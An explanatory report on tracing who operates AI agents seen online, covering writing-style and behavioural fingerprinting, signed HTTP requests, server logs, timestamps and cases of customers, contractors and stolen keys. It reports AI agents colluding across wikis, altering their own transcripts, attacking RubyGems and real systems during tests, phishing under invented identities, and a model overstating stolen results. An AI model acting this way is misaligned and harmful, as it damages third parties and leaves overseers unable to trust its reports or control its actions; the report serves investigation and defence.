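Disguising how a model writes takes more effort than changing its name. Detectors of AI-written text estimate whether a person or a model wrote a passage. Some measure how predictable the words are to a language model, because models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Others are trained to tell the two apart using large collections of human and machine text. Short or edited passages provide less evidence for either method.

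A detector of AI-written text may help rule out a prankster typing by hand, but it can't distinguish a developer's internal run from a customer's agents or a rival's, because a model wrote the text in all three cases.

Other methods try to identify the particular model. Sun and colleagues, in a 2025 study cited by Pasquini and colleagues, trained a classifier on models' answers, and it told five companies' models apart with 97% accuracy. Much of what distinguished the models was their word choice. Agents are harder to identify because a website often receives only a few search terms or form entries from them.

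Pasquini and colleagues dealt with this by designing decoys that required agents to write text. To obtain a set of passwords, for example, an agent had to write a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. Their program broke the text into runs of two to five characters and gave more weight to runs that are rare in most texts. It then averaged the results into a profile and searched for the known model with the most similar profile.

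The researchers identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs on two decoys, mostly from the names the agents declared. Using the writing alone, their program picked the right model in 45% of runs on one decoy and 54% on the other, compared with about 7% for guessing. The 45% figure fell to 36% on kinds of task the program had not seen before.

The method did better in a smaller test with six models. Even when agents gave a false name as instructed, the program identified the right model from their writing in 77% of runs. But it already had samples of each model doing the same kind of task with the same surrounding software.

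An agent's model works through a harness, the software that gives it tools, passes on its instructions and carries out its actions. A change of harness can make the model harder to identify by its behaviour. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and timing of 14 models as they looked up facts on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon. They trained a classifier to identify the models from these records and scored it by F1, which combines the share of a model's sessions the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that model. Scores for individual models ranged from 45% to 96%. When they trained the classifier on one harness and tested it on another, its performance fell almost to chance. Training on both harnesses raised the average score to between 74% and 81%.

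Differences between harnesses help identify a product. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, used the timing of requests, technical details of the connection and actions on the page to tell six browsing agents apart from each other, from people and from ordinary crawlers with 100% accuracy. Accuracy would probably be lower on the open web, because every agent in the study followed the same instructions on the same seven pages, 30 times. Three of the agents ran on the same OpenAI model, so the differences between those three came from the harness and its surroundings. One of the connection details, the order in which a program lists its encryption methods, probably reflected the machine the agent ran on.

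In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) distinguished seven browsing agents by their typing, scrolling and mouse movements. Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one of the seven.

All of these methods compare a visitor with known examples, which don't include unreleased models. A classifier that has to choose from a fixed list will match an unreleased model to the most similar one on the list. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried to detect unknown models instead and did only modestly better than chance for most of them. Seed-2-lite was the easiest model to recognise when it was on the list, but when it was left off, detection was worse than chance on three of four sets of tasks. This matters for internal runs because a developer may be testing an unreleased model.

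Even if the model is correctly identified, either a customer or the developer's own staff could have run it. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, the operator may have no relationship with the developer. Identifying the model would point more directly to an internal run if nobody outside the company had access to it, but then the developer would probably be the only party with samples to compare.

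### Signed requests

A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake than a name or a style. For *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, Willison (2025) set up a web page that recorded every detail of incoming requests, then told ChatGPT's browsing agent to visit it. The request contained an ordinary Chrome user agent and three lines that follow the HTTP Message Signatures standard, published in February 2024.

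The standard uses a pair of keys. OpenAI signs requests with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes the matching public key in a directory on chatgpt.com. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to make one.

In Willison's request, the Signature-Agent line gave the address chatgpt.com. The Signature-Input line listed what the signature covered: the website's name, the type of request, the path of the page and the Signature-Agent line. It also contained the key's identifier, a random value for one-time use, and the signature's start and expiry times, which were exactly an hour apart. The third line held the signature.

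A website checks such a request in five steps:

1. Read the address in Signature-Agent and confirm that it belongs to the company in question. An impostor can publish a key at an address of its own and sign correctly with it.
2. Fetch the key directory from that address and find the key with the right identifier.
3. Rebuild the signed text from the request that actually arrived.
4. Use the public key to test whether the signature fits that text.
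5. Confirm that the signature has not expired and that the random value has not appeared before.

The signed fields make it hard to reuse a signature elsewhere. If someone copied the signature Willison received and sent it to another website, the check would fail because the rebuilt text would contain a different name. Someone could resend it to the same page within the hour, but a website that stores the random values would detect the repeat.

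The signature in Willison's example did not cover the body of the request, which is where the text of a wiki edit would normally be. Such a signature alone would show that the key holder sent a request to that path, but not what the edit said. The standard also lets senders sign a summary of the body.

To use a signature as evidence later, an investigator also needs a copy of the public key in use at the time and a log that kept all three lines. An ordinary server log contains neither. An expired signature can still be verified years later, because the expiry time only limits how long a website should accept the request.

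A valid signature ties the request to whoever holds the private key, which rules out an impostor unless someone has stolen the key. It doesn't establish who gave the agent its task. Cloudflare's entry for ChatGPT agent lists the same key directory and says end users can control the agent. A valid signature from that agent therefore suggests that a ChatGPT user gave it the task, but that user could be an OpenAI employee.

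An investigator can learn almost nothing from a missing signature. An impostor's requests would lack OpenAI's signature, but so would requests from a customer who runs an OpenAI model in their own harness, because neither has the key. An internal test at OpenAI may use a simple download tool that doesn't sign its requests. If an agent goes through a relay that makes a new request, the original signature won't reach the website. A missing signature is evidence against OpenAI's involvement only if the visitor claims to be a product for which OpenAI signs every request.

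Willison's experiment also produced a mistaken attribution. About a minute after ChatGPT's visit, the test page received a request from Bingbot, Microsoft's search crawler, and a second test page received one from the Russian search engine Yandex. Willison confirmed that both crawlers were genuine and publicly concluded that ChatGPT was leaking the addresses of the pages it visited. A reader then asked about a Cloudflare setting that alerts search engines to changed pages. Willison had turned the setting on and forgotten about it. He had identified all three visitors correctly but was wrong about why the two crawlers came.

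### Identifiers for agents

In May 2025 Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth, which applies these signatures to automated visitors in general. In October it published a format for registries where websites can look up agents that sign their requests and find the agents' keys. Google's documentation mentioned an experimental version in March 2026. PPC Land describes adoption among AI companies as limited, so most sites still have to rely on published address lists.

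Web Bot Auth can identify a company or a product. A more ambitious scheme would give each agent, or each task, its own number, like a car's number plate. The owner of a damaged website could report the number, and the company that issued it could look up the account that started the agent. This would help establish who the operator was, which names, styles and company-wide signatures don't show.

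The main objection to giving agents identifying numbers is privacy. If an agent showed every website the same number, the websites could combine their records and track its user from a pharmacy to a bank to a dating site, even if the agent changed its IP address and deleted its cookies. An issuer could reduce the risk by giving the agent a new random number for each site and revealing the account behind it only under a court order. The issuer would then hold a record of which sites its users' agents had visited, and websites would depend on the issuer to keep that record and search it honestly.

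An identifier that names the agent's model also raises a security objection, because it would reveal the model to every site the agent visits, including hostile ones. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that someone who knows which model is behind an agent can choose attacks that work on that model.

An operator who wanted to stay hidden could avoid both kinds of identifier by running a downloaded model and attaching neither. Identifiers are more promising for developers willing to be identified, and the privacy objection is weakest for their internal runs, which usually have no customer to protect. OpenAI or Anthropic could sign its test agents' requests with a key used only for that purpose. A moderator who found such a signature in a log would know that the visit came from the developer's own testing and whom to contact about it.

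## Server logs and timestamps

Few agents sign their requests, so a site owner who wants to trace one usually starts with the server log. In a format that many web servers use, the sample request for the page on cashiers' wages would produce a line like this, with the user agent shortened:

```
203.0.113.7 - - [16/Jun/2026:02:04:17 +0000] "GET /wiki/CashierWages HTTP/1.1" 200 5120 "-" "Mozilla/5.0 (X11; Linux x86_64) Chrome"
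```

The line begins with the IP address. The two dashes after it stand for user names that the visitor did not supply. The date and time follow, with "+0000" showing that the time is in UTC, the international reference time. The line then gives the page requested, a result code (200 means the server answered normally), the size of the reply in bytes, the page whose link the visitor followed (here none) and the user agent.

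If the request had been an edit, the line would normally show that the visitor submitted something, but not what they wrote. The text survives only if the wiki keeps it in its edit history. The line also lacks the source port.

### Address, port and exact time

A shared gateway's table includes the source port of each connection, a number up to 65,535. Suppose the gateway behind 203.0.113.7 kept these records for 16 June:

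| Machine | Source port | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0.4.17 | 40112 | 02:03:50 | 02:04:20 |
| 10.0.4.92 | 51377 | 02:04:01 | 02:04:44 |
| 10.0.7.5 | 40112 | 02:04:21 | 02:05:10 |

With only the address and the minute, 02:04, the cloud provider would find three matching machines. Adding port 40112 narrows them to two, because the gateway gave that port to a second machine one second after the first had finished with it. The exact time, 02:04:17, leaves only 10.0.4.17. But if the website's clock had been five seconds fast, its log would have read 02:04:22, and the provider would have picked 10.0.7.5 instead.

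*Logging Recommendations for Internet-Facing Servers* (RFC 6302; Durand, Gashinsky and colleagues, 2011) recommends that servers log the source port and a time accurate to the second as well as the IP address. It sets out best practice for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It notes that some gateways reuse a port almost immediately while others wait several minutes, and that a website cannot know which kind its visitors are using.

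Many websites don't follow RFC 6302's advice to log source ports. *Approaches to Address the Availability of Information in Criminal Investigations*, a draft written for the IETF, says that servers do not routinely log them and that police find it increasingly difficult to identify suspects as a result. Logging source ports also raises a privacy objection, because the logs can single out any visitor, not just an intruder. In June 2014, a message to an IETF mailing list with the same title as the RFC, *Logging Recommendations for Internet-Facing Servers*, reported concerns about RFC 6302 "in the wake of the revelations about surveillance".

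An investigator needs both the port logged by the website and the gateway's own table. RFC 6302 says that providers should keep such a table but leaves the details to others.

### Clocks and time zones

The time in a log comes from the server's own clock. Most servers correct their clocks over the network, but if the correction fails, a clock can drift by minutes before anyone notices. An investigator can measure the current error by sending the server a request at a known time and comparing that with the logged time, although the error may have been different on the day of the incident. Apache normally logs when a request arrived, and nginx when it finished answering, so a slow page can appear several seconds later in an nginx log than in an Apache log.

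The visitors' own messages can sometimes be used to check the server's clock. Willison quotes a notice in which an agent on the German wiki warned that someone was deleting pages "as of external 14:04 UTC". If the wiki's edit history dates that notice to 14:05 UTC, the clock the agent used and the wiki's clock probably agree to within a minute or so.

Time zones cause larger errors. Durand and colleagues prefer logs in UTC because the time zone can get lost as people pass an entry along. In June, German clocks are two hours ahead of UTC, so 02:04 local time is 00:04 UTC. German clocks went back an hour on 25 October 2026, so an entry for 02:30 that night without a time zone could refer to either of two moments an hour apart.

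### Retention and deletion

Websites delete old logs to save space and, in the European Union, because data protection law limits how long they may keep personal data, which can include IP addresses. On Ubuntu, a common operating system for servers, the standard settings for Apache keep 14 days of logs. The agents made their last edits on 2 July, and the researchers published their report on 4 September. By then, a wiki with those settings would have had no entries from before late August. The investigators were lucky in this case because the German site publishes its visitors' IP addresses, according to a warning on collusion.wiki.

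Edit histories also have gaps. According to collusion.wiki, the wikis that the agents used had different rules about which edits to keep. DSEWiki saved all edits over 64 characters, and Fractal saved all those over 100. The researchers rebuilt most of the deleted pages from the edit histories, but a few are unrecoverable.

Under these rules, an 80-character message would survive on DSEWiki but might be missing from Fractal, and a short reply such as "yes, same answer here" might be missing from both. If Fractal's history contains fewer short messages, the agents may have written to each other differently there, or the wiki may have kept fewer of them. Missing messages also lengthen the gaps between the remaining ones, so a live conversation can look like occasional notes.

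People can also remove evidence. A moderator who deletes spam may delete the only copy of the text. An intruder who gains control of a server can rewrite its log, and Durand and colleagues warn that tampering can destroy evidence. A copy of the log is harder to alter if the server sends each line to another machine as it writes it. A developer's internal records can also be altered, as when agents in the Hugging Face incident changed some of their own transcripts.

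### A time inside a package name

The uploader of a file may also leave a time in its name. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*, list packages that agents uploaded to the code store in May, and one of them is called "oaitest1778473828". The number appears to be a Unix time, a count of seconds since midnight UTC on 1 January 1970. It can be converted by hand:

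1. A day has 86,400 seconds. Dividing 1,778,473,828 by 86,400 gives 20,584 whole days, with 16,228 seconds left over.
2. From 1 January 1970 to 1 January 2026 is 20,454 days, including 14 leap days. That leaves 130 days, and 130 days after 1 January is 11 May.
3. The remaining 16,228 seconds make 4 hours, 30 minutes and 28 seconds.

The result is 04:30:28 UTC on 11 May 2026, a day when agents were uploading many packages. Coincidence is unlikely, because a random ten-digit number would convert to a time in that week only about once in 15,000 tries. Five other names on the list end in numbers that convert to times between 02:23:50 and 02:24:23 on 12 May. Each has the name or abbreviation of a different version control program just before the number. An agent or a script seems to have worked through the five programs in 33 seconds, adding the current time to each name.

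Other numbers are harder to interpret. The number in "chatoaifetch177855288717" has twelve digits and gives a date in the year 7606 if read as seconds, or in August 1975 if read as milliseconds. Its first ten digits, read as seconds, give 02:28:07 on 12 May, a few minutes after the group of five, which is much more plausible. Most of the numbers on the list have seven digits or fewer and are probably not times.

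Even when the conversion is clearly right, the uploader chose the number, and anyone can work out the Unix time for a given moment and type it into a name. A number entered in good faith may still be wrong if the clock in the agent's sandbox was inaccurate, or it may record when the agent chose the name rather than when it uploaded the package.

The registry's own upload time is stronger evidence because RubyGems' server sets it when the package arrives. A forger would need access to RubyGems' systems to change it, and copies already held by other services might still expose the change. RubyGems lists two times for each version of a package. The registry sets the "created" time, but the "built" time comes from the package, so the uploader controls it. If the time in a name is within a few seconds of the "created" time, the name probably came from a working clock at the time of the upload.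 This match helps to date the agent's actions, but it doesn't show who uploaded the package, because an impostor could produce the same match.

### Inferring links from timing

Timestamps from several log entries can show patterns that a single timestamp can't. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) studied a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026 and found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Of their comments with a readable timestamp, 99.8% were posted on one day.

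Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts. The timing is good evidence of a common script, since four independent accounts would be unlikely to keep arriving at the same posts within seconds of each other, but it does not identify the person behind the script. The four accounts' comments were also more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which Li acknowledges does not fit a single operator well.

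A read that closely follows a write can suggest that one agent was communicating with another. Edit histories contain only writes, so an investigator needs the server log to see the reads. If one address saves a page with an odd name and three others request that page within a minute, agents using those three addresses may have been waiting for it, or the requests may have come from crawlers that watch the wiki's list of recent changes. Willison made this kind of mistake over the Bingbot visit, which came about a minute after ChatGPT's. A reply that uses the content of the first message is much better evidence of communication. On 20 June one agent on the German wiki posted a technical tip, and 14 minutes later another reported that the tip had worked.

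When many agents stop at the same time, it suggests that they are under common control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, found that a large fraction of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at around 01:30 on 12 July. The investigators had seen no messages in which agents expected to run out of budget then, so they concluded that an outside process had probably ended the runs. They had to reconstruct the times, which may be slightly wrong, but a small error would not matter much to this inference.

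An investigator who had only a website's log would have to rule out more explanations. Agents with different operators also stop together if the website goes down, if it blocks an address they share, or if a cloud provider has a fault. The investigator can check whether ordinary visitors kept coming and whether other customers of the same provider disappeared too. On the German wiki, the agents stopped abruptly on 22 June, a day after the first visit from an OpenAI-related address, and that sequence is more informative than the stop alone.

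### When a match in time means little

A match between two incidents is weak evidence of a link if it would probably have happened anyway. Agents edited the German wikis on 26 of the 30 days before they stopped. Suppose another website was attacked during those 30 days. The attack would very probably fall on an editing day if the same swarm did it, but a stranger attacking on a random day would also have a 26 in 30 (87%) chance of hitting one.

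The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a clue is under one explanation than under another. Here it is therefore at most 1 divided by 0.87, or about 1.15, which would raise an investigator's estimate of the probability of a link from 50% to at most about 54%.

More precise timestamps don't always help. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, an average of more than one a minute, so almost any online event that week had a fair chance of falling within a minute of an edit.

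Collusion.wiki dates the first known attempt by OpenAI's agents to edit a public wiki to 11 May and their first messages to each other inside OpenAI to 12 May. The mass upload to RubyGems took place on the same two days. These dates alone don't show that the three events are connected, because a developer may run many groups of agents at once. The wiki activity also overlapped with the activity inside OpenAI that led up to the Hugging Face attack, but a different swarm probably carried out the activity behind that attack.

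Timestamps are more useful when combined with content. Reuters reported that many investigators found agent activity on other websites by searching for the same strings of text that appeared on the German wiki, left at around the same time. An unusual string is unlikely to appear twice by chance, and a similar date makes it less likely that someone copied the string after the story became public.

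### The Moltbook study

Li also tried to use timing to distinguish autonomous accounts on the social network Moltbook from accounts whose owners told them what to post. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that wakes them at intervals using what its makers call a heartbeat. According to Li, Moltbook's instructions told agents to wait at least four hours between visits. An agent should therefore post at fairly regular intervals unless its owner steps in.

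The study measured this by the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their mean. Intervals of 3.8, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.2 hours have a mean of 4 hours and a CoV of about 0.05. Intervals of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 15 hours have the same mean but a CoV of 1.8. Li left out comments, which agents often write in reaction to others, and classified the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts:

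| CoV | Li's reading | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Ambiguous | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

The study had no accounts known to be autonomous or human-steered, so Li used an unplanned outage to test the method. Moltbook went offline after a security breach, for about 44 hours according to Li, and every agent needed new login details when the site returned on 3 February. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that the irregular accounts were run by people who noticed the restart and logged their agents back in.

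The test is less convincing than those figures suggest. Even an agent with a perfectly regular heartbeat needed its owner to log it back in, so the order of return may show which owners were paying attention. Li's account of that order is also inconsistent, because another passage says that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before human operators did, and gives an autonomous share of 47.9% for 3 to 6 February, up from 9.2% just before the shutdown. The length of the shutdown is unclear too. Li says it lasted from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 UTC on 3 February, which is almost 68 hours. A start on 1 February, the date given elsewhere in the study, would fit the 44 hours.

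The shutdown may have distorted the classification it was meant to test. Li's procedure discards intervals of less than a second but keeps long ones. An agent that posted every four hours throughout the fourteen-day study, except during the shutdown, would have had about 72 intervals of four hours and one of at least 44 hours. Its CoV would be just over 1, which counts as human-influenced.

A regular heartbeat does not always produce regular posts either, because an agent can wake up and not post. If it posts with the same probability *p* at each heartbeat, its CoV tends towards √(1 − *p*). It is therefore likely to score below 0.5 only if it posts at more than 75% of its heartbeats. An agent that posts at half of them tends towards 0.71 and would look ambiguous, even if nobody had intervened since it was set up.

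Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Form Without Function* that accounts with irregular timing can be automated. They examined the 100 most active lasting accounts on Moltbook, counting comments as well as posts, and found irregular timing in 99. Yet the median gap between actions was under four minutes, and the busiest account acted 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than any person can type. The accounts acted in rapid bursts separated by idle periods. Zerhoudi and colleagues also give the heartbeat as 30 minutes rather than four hours. Moltbook changed its instructions six times in the 40 days they studied, so both figures may have been right at different times, and each change could have disturbed the timing of agents that nobody was steering.

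Regular timing is therefore stronger evidence that a machine was posting than irregular timing is that a person was. But as Li acknowledges, an owner can write posts in advance and schedule them, so regularly timed posts may still be a person's words. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), which applies the method to online markets, more cautiously calls regular timing "automation-consistent behavior".

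Neither label identifies the operator. The breach had exposed the access keys of about 1.5 million agents, and anyone with a key could post as that agent, so the person controlling an account may not have been its owner.

### Why working hours mislead

Investigators have long converted the times of an intruder's actions into different time zones to look for one that fits an office day. The 2014 indictment used this method to match intruders' hours to the working day in Shanghai. Activity from 00:00 to 09:00 UTC fits an eight-to-five day in Shanghai, but also in Singapore and Perth, so even when the intruders are people, the method suggests a time zone rather than a country.

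AI agents' activity does not follow office hours. In the Hugging Face attack, many agents joined after OpenAI launched further sets on 10 and 11 July, and messages peaked on 11 July, a Saturday. An analyst looking for a working-week pattern in the timestamps would have learned little about where the staff who launched the agents were.

The package name from RubyGems gives a similar result. At 04:30:28 UTC on Monday 11 May, it was 9:30 on Sunday evening in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and lunchtime on Monday in Shanghai. Neither city looks like a good match if the timestamp is expected to fall within working hours. But an agent run by a developer in either city could have chosen the name at that moment.

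## Customers, contractors, stolen accounts and rival companies

Even when names, style and timing point to one developer's model, someone other than the developer may have started the agent. In September 2026 the research lab Transluce reported agent activity on the websites of several US federal agencies and state governments. Transluce found that some of it was "not clearly attributable to OpenAI" (quoted in Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*).

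If OpenAI did not run those agents, there are several kinds of operator who might have:

| Who ran the agent | What the target's log may show | Record that would identify the operator | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The customer's own machine, or the developer's servers if the agent runs there | Account details and transcripts | The developer, or a cloud company that sells the model |
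| Contractor | A machine used for tests | Test settings, transcripts and network logs | The contractor and the developer |
| Thief, or buyer of stolen access | The thief's machine or a relay | The relay's logs | Whoever runs the relay |
| User of a downloaded model | The user's machine or a relay | Files on the user's machine | The user |
| Rival company | An unfamiliar address, perhaps with the developer's name or style | Account data if the rival used the real model, or the rival's own files if it used an imitation | The developer or the rival |

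### Matching a transcript to a log

An agent often leaves two sets of records. When its harness runs on the operator's own computer, the harness sends the task and the results so far to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another company's service. The model replies with the next action, and the harness carries it out, such as requesting a page from a website. The company that hosts the model can record the exchange between the harness and the model, while the website logs only the harness's request to it.

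A website can therefore receive hundreds of requests that Claude chose to make and log no Anthropic addresses. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally works this way. ChatGPT's browsing agent doesn't, because OpenAI runs its browser.

An investigator can match a victim's logs to a developer's transcripts by comparing their content and times. Suppose a hospital logs failed logins for the user names "radiology2", "radiology3" and "nightdesk" at 14:02:09, 14:02:11 and 14:02:15, from a rented machine in Warsaw. If a developer finds a transcript in which its model issued commands for those three logins in the same sequence, each about a second earlier, the account behind the transcript almost certainly ran the agent. The hospital can't search the developer's transcripts, so it has to send its log entries to the developer. If it doesn't know which model was involved, it may have to ask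 several developers.

The developer may find nothing because another company hosted its model. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a case about stolen accounts, states that the service at the time stored prompts and outputs for up to 30 days in the customer's part of the world, together with an identifier for the customer's resource. It stored no prompts or outputs for customers whom Microsoft had allowed to turn off abuse monitoring. If an Azure customer had made the last edits on the German wiki on 2 July, the prompts might have been gone by 1 August, five weeks before the researchers published.

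### A customer: GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

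People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from looking around a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this partly on the accounts' sustained peak rate of several operations a second. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which is more consistent with sorting through stolen files than with explaining things to a reader.

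A victim would have seen much less. The group's software ran commands on dedicated machines and relied mostly on open-source security tools. The victim's log would probably have contained the address of one of those machines, or of a relay, and nothing that pointed to Claude. Anthropic had the group's prompts and the results returned to the model, but it could not see whether the group was also using other companies' models.

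Transcripts like these can mislead investigators. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms, so an investigator who took the prompts at face value might have blamed a contractor. Claude's output also overstated its results, sometimes listing stolen passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. A break-in reported in a transcript therefore has to be confirmed by checking the victim's systems. Anthropic writes that it "validated" the successful intrusions but doesn't describe how.

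The report explains why Anthropic thinks Claude worked largely alone, but not why it thinks the group worked for China. It describes the operation as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, and mentions evidence that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term use. That would suit the intelligence services of several countries. Investigators can recognise an intruder by its custom software, but the group's tools were public, so they would not have helped much. Anthropic may have had better evidence, such as payment details, the accounts' IP addresses or the language of the prompts, but it published none of it.

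Anthropic also published no technical indicators, such as the addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that security companies often release so that others can search their own systems for them. It is fair to criticise this omission, because a bank that suspects it was a target can't use the report to check, and a rival security company can't compare GTG-1002 with the Chinese groups it already tracks. Anthropic did inform affected organisations, the authorities and industry partners, so some people outside the company may have been able to test its conclusions privately.

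The public evidence that the agents ran on outside accounts is better than the evidence that the Chinese state was involved. Anthropic could see the accounts in its own records, and it had little to gain by announcing that its product had helped spies. The link to the Chinese state needed further evidence, and outsiders have only Anthropic's word for it.

The FBI's December 2026 warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks*, lists about 100 IP addresses connected with automated attacks but does not name the attackers. The FBI cautions that cloud providers may since have reassigned the addresses.

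### A contractor: Irregular

Developers hire other companies to test their models, and the tests can reach the public internet by mistake. Irregular, an Israeli company, provides environments for testing how well models can break into computers. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all compromised real systems during such tests.

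The Anthropic tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to its prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the access on. When Claude came across real systems, it treated them as part of the exercise. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said that six runs affected three organisations, and that four of those runs affected the same one. McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, dates the first compromise to April 2026.

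In one of the three incidents, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python code, and 15 real systems ran it. A security company became a victim by installing the package, according to SecurityWeek's *Prompted by OpenAI Disclosure, Anthropic Finds Its Own Models Hacked 3 Organizations*. The OpenAI model broke into a website that happened to share a name with the fictional target in Irregular's exercise. The website's owner could have investigated every competitor and former employee without finding anyone with a motive.

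Technical evidence might also have led investigators to different conclusions. If they had traced all of the attacks to Irregular's machines, they could reasonably have concluded that a single operator was behind them. If they had instead identified the models from their behaviour, they would have found three developers. Both findings could be correct, because one operator can run models from several developers on its machines.

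Comparing an agent's style with samples from known models would have been little use in at least one case. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) lists the Claude models involved as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend to release, so outsiders would have had no samples of the internal model.

A contractor's involvement doesn't show who the operator was. Anthropic refers to its own evaluation prompt and its own evaluation runs, so it seems to have launched the agents, with Irregular supplying the environment. If so, these were internal runs on a contractor's network. If Irregular had instead bought access to Claude and started the agents itself, it would have been the operator, and its account might have looked like any other customer's in Anthropic's records. Anthropic also writes that the models reached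 the internet "from within or while interacting with" Irregular's environment, so some of the traffic may have come from machines outside it.

To resolve this, an investigator would want the contract, the settings of each test, the developer's transcripts and the environment's network logs. At least two companies hold these records, and they don't have to show them to outsiders. Irregular's spokesperson told Martin that the three companies' incidents were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", but Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected any other client. An organisation that found similar traces in its logs in spring 2026 therefore could not safely limit its suspicions to the three developers that had come forward.

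Governments test models too. Martin also describes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 had access to the internet. The model posed online as invented people, inserted malicious code into a real software project and targeted developers with phishing emails. Anthropic made the model, but a British government body was operating it. Someone who received one of those emails would have needed the institute's records to learn who the operator was.

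### Stolen and resold access: Storm-2139

An operator can use someone else's account instead of opening their own. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited images through the Azure OpenAI Service. An API key is a string of characters, in this case 52, that a program includes in each request to identify the customer. Thieves had taken keys from several companies, including firms in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

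Microsoft calls the group behind this scheme Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the members into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted them and supplied access, and users who made the images. The case involved no agents, but an agent can also run on a stolen key.

According to the complaint, a request for an image travelled like this:

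1. A user typed a description of the image into the group's program.
2. The program sent the request, with a stolen key, through a relay that a provider controlled.
3. The relay passed it through a Cloudflare tunnel to Microsoft's servers.
4. Microsoft's service accepted the key and returned an image.
5. The relay saved a copy on a computer with an Amazon address in Virginia, then sent the image to the user.

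An investigator would have reached a different answer from each record along this route. The key belonged to an innocent customer, perhaps the firm in Pennsylvania. The saved copy was at an address in Amazon's cloud, while the person who had asked for the image might be in Argentina. The image carried a label that correctly identified the Azure OpenAI Service as the technology that made it, but the label contained no information about the user, and the group's software could replace it with another.

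Microsoft could compare the suspicious requests with the customer's normal use. If a firm has spent a year summarising invoices from two office addresses, and its key suddenly requests pictures of celebrities through a relay, theft is a much better explanation than a change in the firm's work. An investigator needs the relay's logs to trace those requests to a user. The group's relay logged events and prompts, but the people who controlled it were suspects.

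A lawsuit helped Microsoft identify members of the group. In December 2024 it sued ten unnamed defendants in Virginia, and the court let it seize a website the group relied on. When the filings became public in January, members began guessing one another's identities in channels Microsoft was watching. Anonymous posters gave what they said was one member's real first name and linked to a LinkedIn profile. Several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. In February Microsoft named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

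The emails are weak evidence on their own, because a suspect has an obvious reason to accuse someone else. Microsoft could also connect the aliases with particular websites and code repositories, which is more persuasive. But these are one side's allegations in a complaint, and the defendants had not yet answered them in court.

By late 2026 officials were treating resold access as part of a much wider problem. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes a 24 November warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to the spread of hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The FBI's December warning describes attackers hijacking service accounts and API tokens, whose activity then blends in with normal business, but it does not discuss resellers in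 its account of the threat.

Resale makes an account less reliable evidence of who the operator is. If 40 people buy access from the same reseller, their requests may arrive under one key, and the developer will see what looks like one customer who writes in six languages and is active at all hours. Someone emailed Microsoft's lawyers claiming that a relay selling stolen Azure access had more than 3,500 users. The sender may have exaggerated, but even a tenth of that number would leave an investigator with 350 candidates for each request.

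### A Chinese model: the Zhuhai operator

If someone downloads a model and runs it on their own hardware, the model's developer has no account or transcript to search. The operator's computer may hold the only record of what the model did.

Investigators rarely see such a computer, but in 2026 an agent accidentally exposed its operator's files. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who gave an agent instructions through the messaging app Telegram. In response to one command, the agent started a file server in the hacker's home folder, which made the contents public. Unit 42 found target lists, command history, API keys and the agent's session logs.

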